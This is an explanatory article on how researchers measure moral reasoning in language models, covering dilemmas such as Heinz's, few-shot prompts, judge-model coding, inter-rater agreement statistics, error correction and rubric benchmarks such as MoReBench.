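# Measuring moral reasoning in language models with few-shot prompts and coded answers

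## From a moral dilemma to a coded answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers who study how these models handle moral questions have taken much of their method from psychology. They give the model a moral dilemma, sometimes after showing it a few solved cases, and collect its answers. They then sort the answers, or the reasons in them, into categories such as "consequentialist" or "deontological" and count how many fall into each. The field is young and growing quickly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, with a doubling time of just over 14 months.

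A finding such as "60 per cent of the model's answers were consequentialist" depends on the model, but also on the dilemma, the wording of the question, any solved cases in the prompt, the number of answers and the rules for sorting them.

### The dilemma and the prompt

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began his research on moral development in the 1950s, used a story about a man named Heinz. Heinz's wife is dying, and one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it charges $2,000 a dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half of that, and the druggist will neither lower the price nor wait for the rest. Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done it, and why. He was interested in their reasons and cared little whether they answered yes or no.

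Researchers now use the story to test language models. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) includes it as one of nine dilemmas, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) as one of six. Because the story is famous, a model's training data may include it along with decades of commentary. Tanmay and colleagues wrote four new dilemmas partly for that reason. Another option is to vary a single situation many times. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) built 640 short cases for *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* In each, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two people or groups. The cases vary the ages, genders, social positions, fitness and numbers of the potential victims.

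The researcher next writes the prompt, the whole text that the model receives. Here is an invented one for Heinz:

> Heinz's wife is dying. One drug could save her, but the only druggist who sells it charges ten times what it costs him. Heinz has raised half the price. The druggist refuses to lower it or to wait for the rest. Is it permissible for Heinz to break in and steal the drug? Give your reasoning step by step, then end with one word: "permissible" or "impermissible".

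This is zero-shot prompting, because the prompt contains no solved cases. The closing word of the answer is the verdict, or final judgement. Any reason given for the verdict is a rationale. The step-by-step text before the verdict is a chain of thought. Here the prompt includes an instruction to write one, but no example.

The wording of a prompt can have unexpected effects. Samway and colleagues told each model to fill in a section headed "Scratchpad" and then a section headed "Decision", where it could write only A or B. For comparison, they reversed the order, but the models overwhelmingly still wrote the scratchpad first. The researchers suspected that the word "Scratchpad" triggered step-by-step thinking, so they replaced it with "Reasoning" in the decision-first version.

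Few-shot prompting adds a small number of demonstrations, worked examples that show a case with its answer and sometimes its reasons. An invented prompt with two demonstrations might run:

> Case: A patient made a nurse promise to keep his illness from his family. His brother asks her about it. Is it permissible for her to tell him? Reasoning: She gave her word, and the patient has a right to decide who knows. Verdict: impermissible.
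>
> Case: A driver on an empty road could run a red light to get an injured stranger to hospital sooner. Is it permissible? Reasoning: The stranger may live because of it, and nobody else comes to harm. Verdict: permissible.
>
> Case: Heinz's wife is dying. [The rest of the story follows, with the same question.] Reasoning:

The model continues from the last word. These two demonstrations teach the format, but they also carry moral content. The one that appeals to a promise and a right ends in a prohibition, while the one that appeals to outcomes ends in permission. A model that picked up this pairing could carry it over to Heinz. A careful researcher would therefore also try demonstrations that break the pairing, and vary their order. How much demonstrations shift moral answers is a question for later, and it doesn't arise in many studies because they use no demonstrations. Kasat and colleagues,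 for instance, compared a plain question, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request to answer as a moral philosopher, all without demonstrations.

### Several answers to one question

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ at an early word and produce different answers.

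A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At 1.0 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while at 0 it always picks the most likely piece of text, so repeated runs should give nearly the same answer. Samway and colleagues drew five answers to each case from most of their models, using temperature 1.0 for the standard models. Kasat and colleagues collected three answers for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt. Tanmay and colleagues kept the temperature at 0 and varied the prompt instead. In their test, the Defining Issues Test, the respondent chooses a resolution, rates twelve ready-made considerations and ranks the four most important, without writing out any reasons. Tanmay and colleagues put the twelve considerations in eight different orders and the three possible resolutions in all six possible orders, which gave 48 prompts per dilemma.

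Suppose that the zero-shot prompt about Heinz produced these two answers, both invented:

> Answer A. If Heinz does nothing, his wife will probably die. If he steals the drug, the druggist loses money that he can earn back. The theft prevents far more harm than it causes. Permissible.

> Answer B. Heinz has a duty to protect his wife, and she has a right to live. The druggist's claim to a profit cannot override that right. Permissible.

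A tally of verdicts records two identical answers. A tally of rationales records one appeal to outcomes and one appeal to duties and rights.

### Sorting the reasons

To turn written answers into counts, the researcher needs a coding scheme, which is a set of categories with rules for assigning answers or parts of answers to them. Many schemes use categories from moral philosophy or moral psychology.

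The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism about acts as the view that an act's rightness depends only on consequences, either its own or those of something related to it, such as a general rule. Under utilitarianism, the best-known form, people should bring about the greatest total balance of good over bad. Deontologists judge choices by whether they conform to moral norms. In the familiar versions of deontology, according to the encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden no matter how good their effects.

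A rationale is much narrower than a theory. Answer A weighs a life against some money, which almost any moral outlook allows. A consequentialist, in the philosophical sense, also holds that only consequences count, and Answer A doesn't include that claim. The topic of a reason doesn't determine its type either. A utilitarian can object to a broken promise because of the unhappiness it causes, and a coder who treats every mention of a promise as deontological will misclassify that objection.

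Kohlberg's scheme sorts reasons by the level of development they express. His theory has six stages, in three pairs: pre-conventional (1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and post-conventional (5 and 6). The reasons in the table are invented, and all of them favour the theft.

| Stage | What the reason appeals to | A reason for Heinz to steal the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | The drug cost so little to make that no court would punish him much. |
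| 2 | One's own interests | Life with his wife is worth a spell in prison to him. |
| 3 | The approval of others | Any decent husband would do it. |
| 4 | Law and social order | He may take it if he then pays the druggist and accepts his sentence. |
| 5 | Fair agreements and individual rights | Property law exists to serve people, and here it fails them. |
| 6 | Universal principles | A human life comes before property, whoever's life it is. |

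Each stage also has reasons against the theft. Fear of prison would be Stage 1, and the thought that other patients need the drug just as badly could be Stage 6. Tanmay and colleagues list the standing criticisms that the theory favours individualistic cultures, has a gender bias, and neglects intuition and emotion.

Moral foundations theory, which Tanmay and colleagues credit to the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, holds that people draw on several basic moral concerns and weigh them differently. It does not rank reasons. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) measured five of these concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In its four studies, liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives used all five more evenly. Heinz's story involves at least care (the wife), fairness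 (the price), loyalty (the marriage) and authority (the law).

The same answer can receive quite different codes under different schemes, and sometimes even under the same scheme. Answer B is deontological on most readings. On Kohlberg's scale, its appeal to the right to live points to the post-conventional stages, but another coder might assign it to Stage 3 because it mentions the duty to a wife.

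People can code the answers by hand, but when there are thousands, researchers usually give most of the coding to a judge model, a second language model that receives each answer and returns a code. Samway and colleagues drew up sixteen rationales, eight under each theory, with names like "Max Number of Lives" and "Save the Vulnerable". Their judge received the reasoning without the decision, along with the sixteen labels and a one-line description of each. It could assign several labels, most relevant first, or "Other" if none applied. Kasat and colleagues' judges assigned a main Kohlberg stage with a confidence score and an explanation, plus a secondary stage in borderline cases.

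The judge is also a language model with its own prompt, so that prompt can include demonstrations too. A researcher might show the judge Answer B with the label "deontological" before asking it to code the rest. This would not alter the answers about Heinz, but it could change the count, for instance by teaching the judge to treat any mention of a right as deontological. Samway and colleagues gave their judge no labelled examples. When a paper describes its method as "few-shot", the examples could be in either prompt, so it helps to check which one.

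### What the count estimates

Suppose that the researcher draws 20 answers to the Heinz prompt and the judge codes 12 of them as consequentialist. The share, 12/20 or 0.6, is an estimate of a conditional probability:

P(k | d, w, e)

Here k is a code, such as "the main rationale is consequentialist", and the bar means "given". The letter d stands for the dilemma, w for the wording (the instruction, the order of the options, the required format) and e for the ordered demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt leaves e empty. The model and its settings stay fixed. If any of these changes, the researcher is estimating a different number, which may or may not be close to the old one.

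With the judge's part written out, the expression becomes:

P(k | d, w, e, s, f) = Σ P(y | d, w, e) × P(k | y, s, f)

The sum runs over every answer y the model could give. The first factor is the probability that the model under study writes y. The second is the probability that the judge assigns code k to y, given the coding scheme s and any demonstrations f in the judge's prompt. The final count doesn't separate the two factors, so a change in the judge's prompt can look exactly like a change in the model.

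A small sample gives a rough estimate. If the true share is 0.6 and the draws are independent, the standard error is about 0.11 with 20 answers and 0.22 with five. Because five answers give little information about any one dilemma, researchers pool answers across cases. Five answers to each of 640 cases make 3,200. But the pooled figure is an average over that particular set of cases, and a set with more unequal groups, for example, might well produce a different average.

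When a model refused to answer or broke the required format, Samway and colleagues tried again, up to ten attempts in all. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, and many of the apparent refusals turned out to be formatting failures. Retrying is a reasonable way to get complete data, but it adds a condition to the formula, "given that the answer is valid". A model that refused to discuss Heinz nine times in ten would look the same as one that always answered if their valid answers had the same mix of codes.

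A study also needs to state whether it counts rationales or answers, because one answer can carry several labels. An answer with three consequentialist reasons and one deontological reason weighs differently in a tally of rationales than in a tally of answers. Samway and colleagues score each model by the proportion of its rationales that are consequentialist minus the proportion that are deontological, which ranges from −1 to +1.

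### Verdicts, stated reasons and the process behind them

Samway and colleagues represent a response as a pair (R, D), where D is the decision and R is the reasoning, made up of rationales r₁, r₂ and so on. Both are text that anyone can read. The pair does not include the computation inside the model that produced them. This is true even for "reasoning models", which developers train to write out a long deliberation before they answer, because the deliberation is also text.

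The order of R and D limits what the process could have been. The written reasoning could have influenced the decision only if it came first, because the model then had it in its context when producing the decision. Even then, a model might settle on "permissible" from the first lines of Heinz's story and write a page of reasoning that has no effect on the decision.

Studies have concentrated on verdicts, which are the easiest part of an answer to see. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, all but one of the 69 papers evaluate verdicts, and 33 ask for justifications. None investigated whether the models actually reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave. Kasat and colleagues do code the reasons, but they accept that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has genuine moral reasoning.

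Researchers can therefore interpret the counts in different ways. The counts may reflect the model's moral leanings, a fairly stable tendency to favour some reasons and verdicts over others. They may instead reflect an ability that good demonstrations can bring out but a bare question may not. Kasat and colleagues argue for what they call "moral ventriloquism", the view that the codes record moral language which the model learned in training and uses without the kind of reasoning that such language normally expresses.

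## How answers are sorted into categories, and how accurate the sorting is

All three interpretations are based on the counts, so a coding error affects all of them. Researchers code answers in several ways, from counting words to marking answers against criteria written by philosophers, and these methods are prone to different errors.

### Counting words

The simplest automatic method needs only a list of words for each category. For moral foundations, researchers can use the Moral Foundations Dictionary. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version with terms for the virtues and vices of the five foundations and for morality in general. A program counts the words in an answer that match each foundation and divides each count by the length of the answer, which gives a result such as 2.1 authority words per 100.

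The program ignores how a word is used in the sentence. If the dictionary lists "duty" under authority, then "Heinz has a duty to his wife" and "Duty has nothing to do with it" get the same score. A reason with no listed word ("she'll be gone by Friday") scores zero. Word counts also include vocabulary repeated from the prompt. A model that summarises Heinz's story before answering will repeat "steal" and "druggist", and a demonstration that mentions a right makes the word "right" more likely in the answer. If the number of fairness words rises after such a demonstration, the model may just be copying.

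Counting words works better when the aim is to measure word choice itself. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a study of personal conflicts posted on Reddit, measured how confident a model sounded by counting markers such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracting hedges such as "perhaps" and "seems", and dividing by length. A word list suits this task fairly well, and it always gives the same count for the same text, which a judge model may not.

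### Ranking ready-made reasons

The Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest based on Kohlberg's theory, needs no coder because its designers already assigned most of the twelve considerations to a stage. A few are deliberately meaningless, to catch respondents who don't attend to the content.

The usual result is the P-score, which measures how much weight the respondent gives to post-conventional considerations:

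P = 10 × (4S₁ + 3S₂ + 2S₃ + 1S₄)

S₁ is 1 if the top-ranked consideration belongs to Stage 5 or 6 and 0 if it doesn't, and the other three ranks are scored the same way. If a model ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 as the most important, in that order, and only 12 and 3 belong to Stage 5 or 6, its score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

A respondent who ranks the considerations at random would score an average of 30.56 across the nine dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used. In Heinz's dilemma, three of the twelve considerations are post-conventional, so each rank has a one-in-four chance of holding one, and the expected score is 10 × 10 × 3/12 = 25. For a dilemma with four such considerations, it is 33.3.

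Tanmay and colleagues tested seven models in 2023. GPT-3 averaged 29.84, slightly worse than chance, and GPT-4 averaged 55.68. According to the surveys they cite, college students and average adults score between 40 and 46, and graduate students between 53 and 63. They therefore placed GPT-4's moral reasoning at the level of a graduate student. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the scores don't describe current ones, but the study is still a good example of how the instrument behaves.

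GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions. Given a shorter version, it often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever their content. Because the researchers had shuffled the statements, this pattern produced a score near the random baseline. If they had used one fixed order, it could have produced a very high or very low score, depending on which statements were in those positions.

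A model can also gain several points by skipping a hard question. PaLM-2, a Google model, gave no response to a dilemma about an escaped prisoner, on which all the other models did badly, so its average of 52.24 covers only the remaining eight dilemmas. When Tanmay and colleagues recalculated the other models' averages on the same eight, GPT-4's rose from 55.68 to 58.81.

The larger limitation is that ranking a reason is easier than producing one. A model that ranks a statement about human rights first has recognised that such statements belong at the top, but without the list it might have written about prison sentences instead. The P-score also does not depend on whether the top-ranked consideration supports the resolution the model chose.

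### Coding by hand

People code free-text answers using a codebook, a written coding scheme with examples and rulings on borderline cases. A rule for the Heinz dilemma might be: "Code an appeal to a promise as deontological, unless the objection is to the effects of breaking it." Two coders independently apply a draft of the codebook to the same sample of answers. They compare results, find the categories they confused, revise the rules and try again on fresh answers. Once they agree well enough, they can divide up the remaining answers.

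*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) presents a collection of texts that people annotated for moralizing language and examines the mistakes of five language models. The researchers looked through the mistakes, wrote a manual with definitions and examples, and had two assistants with a background in linguistics sort every false alarm and every miss in parallel.

Some codebook decisions can change the result more than the coders' skill does. One is the choice of unit, the piece of text that receives a code. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and supporting rationales from people and models on 500 moral cases. The models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but even when they did, the models' rationales differed systematically from people's in how much they drew on categories such as harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice and desert. Coding only the verdicts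 would have made the models look much closer to people than they were.

Researchers must also decide how to weight the codes when an answer has several. Suppose an answer receives three codes, most relevant first: consequentialist, deontological, deontological. With equal weights, the consequentialist share minus the deontological share is 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33. If only the first code counts, the score is +1. Samway and colleagues considered five weightings and chose one in which the first code counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, which gives a score of (1 − 0.83)/1.83, or about +0.09. The same codes can therefore make an answer moderately deontological, nearly balanced or entirely consequentialist. The choice of weighting matters most for models that tend to discuss outcomes first and then duties, or the reverse.

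Researchers also have to choose the categories. The Reddit comments that Bulla and colleagues used came with a set of eight moral labels. To fit these to the five-foundation theory, the researchers merged "equality" and "proportionality" into fairness and dropped "thin morality", which matched none of the five foundations. This was reasonable, but it puts comments that demand equal shares in the same category as comments that demand reward for effort, although the two demands often conflict in politics.

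### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who use one category for nearly everything will agree on most answers even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of reliability between two coders, takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did.

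Suppose that two coders sort 100 answers as follows.

| | Coder 2: consequentialist | Coder 2: deontological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: consequentialist | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Coder 1: deontological | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each label 90 of 100 answers "consequentialist" and 10 "deontological", and they agree on 84. By chance, both would choose "consequentialist" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "deontological" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree with probability 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

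Both coders would report that the model is 90 per cent consequentialist, but they agreed on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called deontological. Matching averages therefore do not show that coders agree about individual answers. This matters for further questions, such as whether deontological answers end in "impermissible" more often, because the two coders would be examining almost entirely different sets of answers.

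Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a model to rewrite dilemmas and had two reviewers check 100 of the results. Asked whether the rewriting had changed the intended feature, one reviewer answered yes every time and the other 98 times. They agreed on 98 per cent of the items, but kappa was 0.00 because the agreement expected by chance was also 98 per cent, which left no room to do better than chance. This kappa reflects the lack of variety in the cases and is almost no evidence of how careful the reviewers were.

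For this reason some papers, including *Moralization Corpus*, also report a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence. With two categories, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. The coders in the table would get 0.68 instead of 0.11. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and the full table shows why they differ.

### Handing the codebook to a judge model

To code answers with a judge model, the researcher turns the codebook into a prompt, adds one answer at a time and asks for a code in a format that a program can read. To check the model's coding, people code a sample of the same answers, preferably without seeing the model's codes.

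In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine annotators first saw a model's moral code and explanation, then clicked "yes" if they thought it correct. Their agreement was 0.979 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. This is far above what independent coders of moral text usually reach. People who see the same suggestion first are likely to give the same answer, so the figure doesn't measure how well the annotators would have agreed unaided.

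Researchers often report the match between judge and people for one category at a time, with the human codes as the reference. Precision is the share of the judge's uses of the category that the people also made. Recall is the share of the people's uses that the judge found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Coder 1 in the table is a person and Coder 2 a judge, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.91 for "consequentialist" and 0.20 for "deontological". The plain average of the two F1 scores (macro-F1) is 0.56, while the average weighted by category size is 0.84. If a paper reports only the weighted average, readers may not see that the judge is nearly useless on the rarer category.

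Bulla and colleagues tested several models as coders of moral foundations on about 5,600 Reddit comments. GPT-4 did best, with a weighted F1 of 0.55 across the five foundations. Taking the better of two prompts for each foundation, it scored 0.69 for care, 0.53 for fairness, 0.42 for loyalty, 0.37 for purity and 0.30 for authority. The worst case was authority under a single prompt that asked for everything at once, where precision was 0.13 and recall was 0.82. The ratio of recall to precision implies that GPT-4 found authority about six times as often as the human annotators did.

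These results come from comments that people wrote, after the researchers removed a French politics section on which annotators agreed too little and comments that only one person had coded. A language model's answer to a dilemma is usually more orderly than a Reddit comment, and its principles may be explicit, so a judge might sort it more accurately. But a model's answer also often mentions every consideration before settling on one, which might make the judge less accurate.

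There is less evidence on how accurately models' own answers are coded. Samway and colleagues asked two graduate students in machine learning to check their judge's labels. One rated 64 responses, which gave an F1 of 0.82. The other rated eight, and the kappa of 0.81 between the students is based on those eight, so changing one code would move their raw agreement by 12.5 percentage points. The F1 is encouraging, given that the judge had sixteen labels to choose from, but the kappa is too uncertain to add much.

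In one part of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models commented freely on a conflict, and GPT-4.1-mini then classified each comment by who was blamed. In another part, Gemini 2.5 Flash was used to detect signs in a chain of thought that the model had gone back to check its own conclusion. The table gives kappa for agreement between pairs of people and between the judge model and people.

| What they coded | Two people | Judge and people |
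|---|---|---|
| Who is at fault, in five categories | 0.59 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Whether the narrator is at fault, yes or no | 0.76 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Whether a chain of thought checks its conclusion | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Whether that checking is strong or weak | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The judge was about as reliable as a person on the yes-or-no question of blame but clearly less reliable on the five-way version, partly because it coded 40 per cent of the comments as giving no verdict, while the human coders did so for 15 to 19 per cent. The researchers suspect that it counted hedged advice as abstention. The judge coded only the freely written comments, because the other formats asked the model under study to state its own category. Any comparison between free and structured answers therefore includes the judge's error only in the free answers.

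Judges also disagree with each other. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), two inexpensive models scored the same 3,726 moral answers on three features. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It was 0.72 for the number of stakeholders in an answer, 0.57 for how much uncertainty the answer expressed and 0.39 for the length of its longest causal chain. Even for stakeholders, the two judges gave exactly the same number only 56 per cent of the time. Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

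When several judges code an answer, the rule for resolving their disagreements affects the result. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), three models placed answers on a five-point scale from abstract philosophical reasoning to reasoning about institutions, and no model coded its own answers. Whenever the models disagreed, the researchers used the lowest code. They had predicted high codes, so this rule made their hypothesis harder to confirm, which is a sensible safeguard when testing it. But the rule also makes the codes too low as a description of the answers, especially for the answers the judges found hardest.

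### Whether judges see too much or too little

Recent studies disagree on whether models over-report or under-report moral content, so they don't support a general rule for adjusting published counts. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompted models missed between 58 and 90 per cent of the texts that people had coded for loyalty or sanctity (another name for purity). Smaller models trained specifically for the task did better. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), by contrast, the models found more moral content than the human annotators did, and an independent expert who checked a selection of disputed posts mostly agreed with the models' labels.

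The expert checked posts where the models had found substantially more than the annotators. This sample can show what the annotators missed, but it gives few chances to catch a model's omissions. The check is still a good reason not to treat human codes as the truth. An annotator who marks hundreds of posts will overlook some faint appeals to loyalty, and correctly detecting them lowers a model's measured precision.

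The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the category. Bulla and colleagues split the task in two, first asking whether a comment had any moral content and then which foundations it expressed. With the split, GPT-4's F1 for all foundations rose from 0.50 to 0.55, while GPT-3.5's fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48.

### Labelled examples for the judge

Some judges' prompts also include examples. The prompt for the judge that sorted comments by blame had one short example for each of the five categories, with a note on why that category applied.

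Bulla and colleagues compared prompts with zero, six and twelve examples, drawn at random from comments that people had already coded. The overall F1 of Mixtral, an open model, rose from 0.43 with no examples to 0.48 with twelve. For the smaller Mistral, the F1 for care rose from 0.28 to 0.51 with six examples and barely changed with twelve. But Mixtral's F1 for loyalty fell from 0.21 to 0.15 with six examples and recovered only to 0.19 with twelve. Examples can evidently make a judge better at one category and worse at another, and an overall average won't show this.

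In an earlier study, *Towards Few-Shot Identification of Morality Frames using In-Context Learning*, Roy, Nakshatri and Goldwasser (2023) gave GPT-J, a small open model by current standards, up to five labelled tweets per category. They tested two kinds of prompt, one that asked for the moral foundation directly and one that asked a separate true-or-false question about each foundation. Both did worse at identifying foundations than a conventional classifier trained on a similarly small set of tweets. Prompting did much better than the classifier on the more concrete question of who was causing harm and who was suffering it.

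If a researcher takes the judge's examples from the hand-coded sample, the accuracy test has to exclude those answers, because including answers the judge has already seen can inflate its score. The examples must also stay the same across all the conditions the study compares, because a change in the judge's prompt can itself change how many answers fall into each category.

### Correcting a count for coding errors

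When the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can remove their effect on a share. The calculation needs two rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the probability that the judge applies a code to an answer that deserves it. Specificity is the probability that the judge withholds the code from an answer that doesn't. If π is the true share, the judge will on average report:

observed share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

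The first term contains the answers that the judge correctly coded and the second its false alarms. Solving for π gives:

π = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge codes half of the answers as consequentialist, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is (0.50 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 533 would be consequentialist. The judge would correctly code 453 of them and miscode 47 of the others as consequentialist, for a total of 500.

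The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. Uncertainty in the two rates also carries over to the corrected share. If a hand-coded sample contains only 32 consequentialist answers, a sensitivity of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06, and shifting it by that much in either direction gives corrected shares from roughly 0.49 to 0.58. "True" here means matching the human coders' judgment. When two people sort blame into five categories with a kappa of 0.59, the results depend on whose codes the researcher uses as the standard.

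A bigger danger for few-shot studies is that the judge's error rates can change with the kind of text being judged. Demonstrations change how a model writes, often by design. Suppose the true share of consequentialist answers stays at 0.53, but the demonstrations teach the model to mention outcomes in passing, even in answers that rest on a duty. The judge then mislabels more of those answers as consequentialist, and its specificity drops from 0.90 to 0.75. The measured share is now 0.57, so the model seems to have become more consequentialist even though its reasons haven't changed. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives 0.63, which is even further from the true share.

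The size of the drop in this example is invented, but judges do perform differently on different kinds of text. With the same two-step prompt, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.61 on Reddit comments about everyday life and 0.49 on comments about US politics, where the human annotators also agreed less. So whenever a prompt change alters the style, length or format of the answers, researchers need to hand-code a new sample and estimate the two rates again. The coders shouldn't know which condition an answer came from. Hand-coding a few hundred answers per condition is a lot of work, which is probably why published studies seldom report separate error rates for each prompt.

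### Marking answers against a rubric

With a rubric, a grader answers a list of specific yes-or-no questions about one case instead of choosing a category. The largest example for moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria. In some scenarios a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act by itself. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote the criteria, with at least 20 for each scenario. A second specialist reviewed every list, and the research team then checked it again.

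The criteria cover five aspects of an answer: whether it identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations weigh against one another, offers useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +1 (slightly important) to +3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if it describes something an answer should avoid. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

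An answer satisfies a positively weighted criterion by meeting it and a negatively weighted one by not meeting it. If a rubric has three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets only the first satisfies the first and third. That earns 6 of the 8 possible points, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers describe their scores on that scale, but their printed equation counts an unsatisfied criterion as −1 instead of 0, so its scores run from −1 to 1 and the same answer gets 0.50.

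To choose a judge, Chiu and colleagues had two experts mark three models' responses to 100 scenarios. The experts agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The best judge, GPT-5, reached a macro-F1 of 77.5 out of 100 on its weakest subset of the data. They chose the open model gpt-oss-120b, which reached 76.3 for about an eightieth of the cost. A judge at this level still makes a fair number of errors on individual criteria. Averaging over the 20 or more criteria in each scenario evens out random errors, but a consistent bias, such as leniency towards confident phrasing, would remain.

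The researchers applied the rubrics to the chains of thought of 14 models from 2025. On average, these satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. Scores for the other three aspects were between 50 and 54 per cent. Scores were almost unrelated to the same models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. In a separate set of 150 scenarios with rubrics for particular moral theories, the models did better at reasoning as a Kantian or a utilitarian (about 65 on average) than as an Aristotelian virtue ethicist (58).

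Length complicates these results because a longer text has more chances to satisfy a criterion. In several model families, the smallest model wrote out more of its steps and beat the largest. Chiu and colleagues therefore publish a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. This adjustment is severe enough to reverse a ranking, since a 500-character answer with a score of 40 rises to 80, while a 2,000-character answer with a score of 80 falls to 40. Neither score separates the quality of reasoning from the amount of text very cleanly.

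There is some evidence that the rubrics measure quality and don't simply reward one conclusion. For 30 scenarios, experts tried to write strong analyses in favour of each of the two options. The average scores for the two sides, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. The criteria are also demanding, since even these analyses fell well short of full marks.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that the criteria are demanding in the wrong way. The specialists' instructions required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrote the 44 per cent that failed it. Many of these combined two demands, such as a solution that was "suitable and humane", or required a particular explanation as well as the point itself. When they marked the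 same answers again with the new wording, the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16 points.

GPT-5.4 flagged the criteria for rewriting and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Both were among the 13 models on the list. Vaguer criteria are easier to satisfy, so some increase in scores was inevitable. The new scores are also close together. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, got 89.0, and GPT-5.4 got 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but it could equally mean that the rewritten rubric no longer requires much. Having specialists rewrite the same criteria without seeing any model's answers could help show which explanation is right. For now, the wording of the criteria accounts for a larger difference in scores than the choice of model does.

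## The view that coded answers show a model's moral leanings

To say that a model has moral leanings is to claim only that it has a tendency that a careful count can measure. The claim doesn't require the model to believe anything. Similarly, an insurer can call a driver cautious after enough recorded journeys without knowing what the driver was thinking. But if the view is right, the tendency should also appear in new dilemmas, and it should differ between models in ways that their training could explain.

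### Probabilities in place of beliefs

Much of the statistical groundwork comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their dataset, MoralChoice, has 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises".

In 687 of the scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as a driver waiting for a pedestrian rather than running them over. GPT-4 drafted these, and three paid annotators voted on whether each had a clear answer. The other 680 are hard. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers wrote 100 hard cases by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more from prompts with five examples each, and then removed duplicates and nonsense.

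Every model saw every scenario in six forms. One template asked for A or B, another asked the model to repeat the action it preferred, and a third asked it to compare the two, each with the actions in both orders. For a single form x, the probability of an action a is:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x)

The sum runs over every answer s that amounts to choosing a, so "A", "I refuse" and "I would not help her" all count towards the same action. Since nobody can list every possible answer, Scherrer and colleagues sampled five or ten answers per form and used the share that chose a. Averaging over the six forms gives what they call the marginal action likelihood. They measured indecision by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 if the model always picks the same action, about 0.72 if it splits 80–20, and 1 if it splits evenly.

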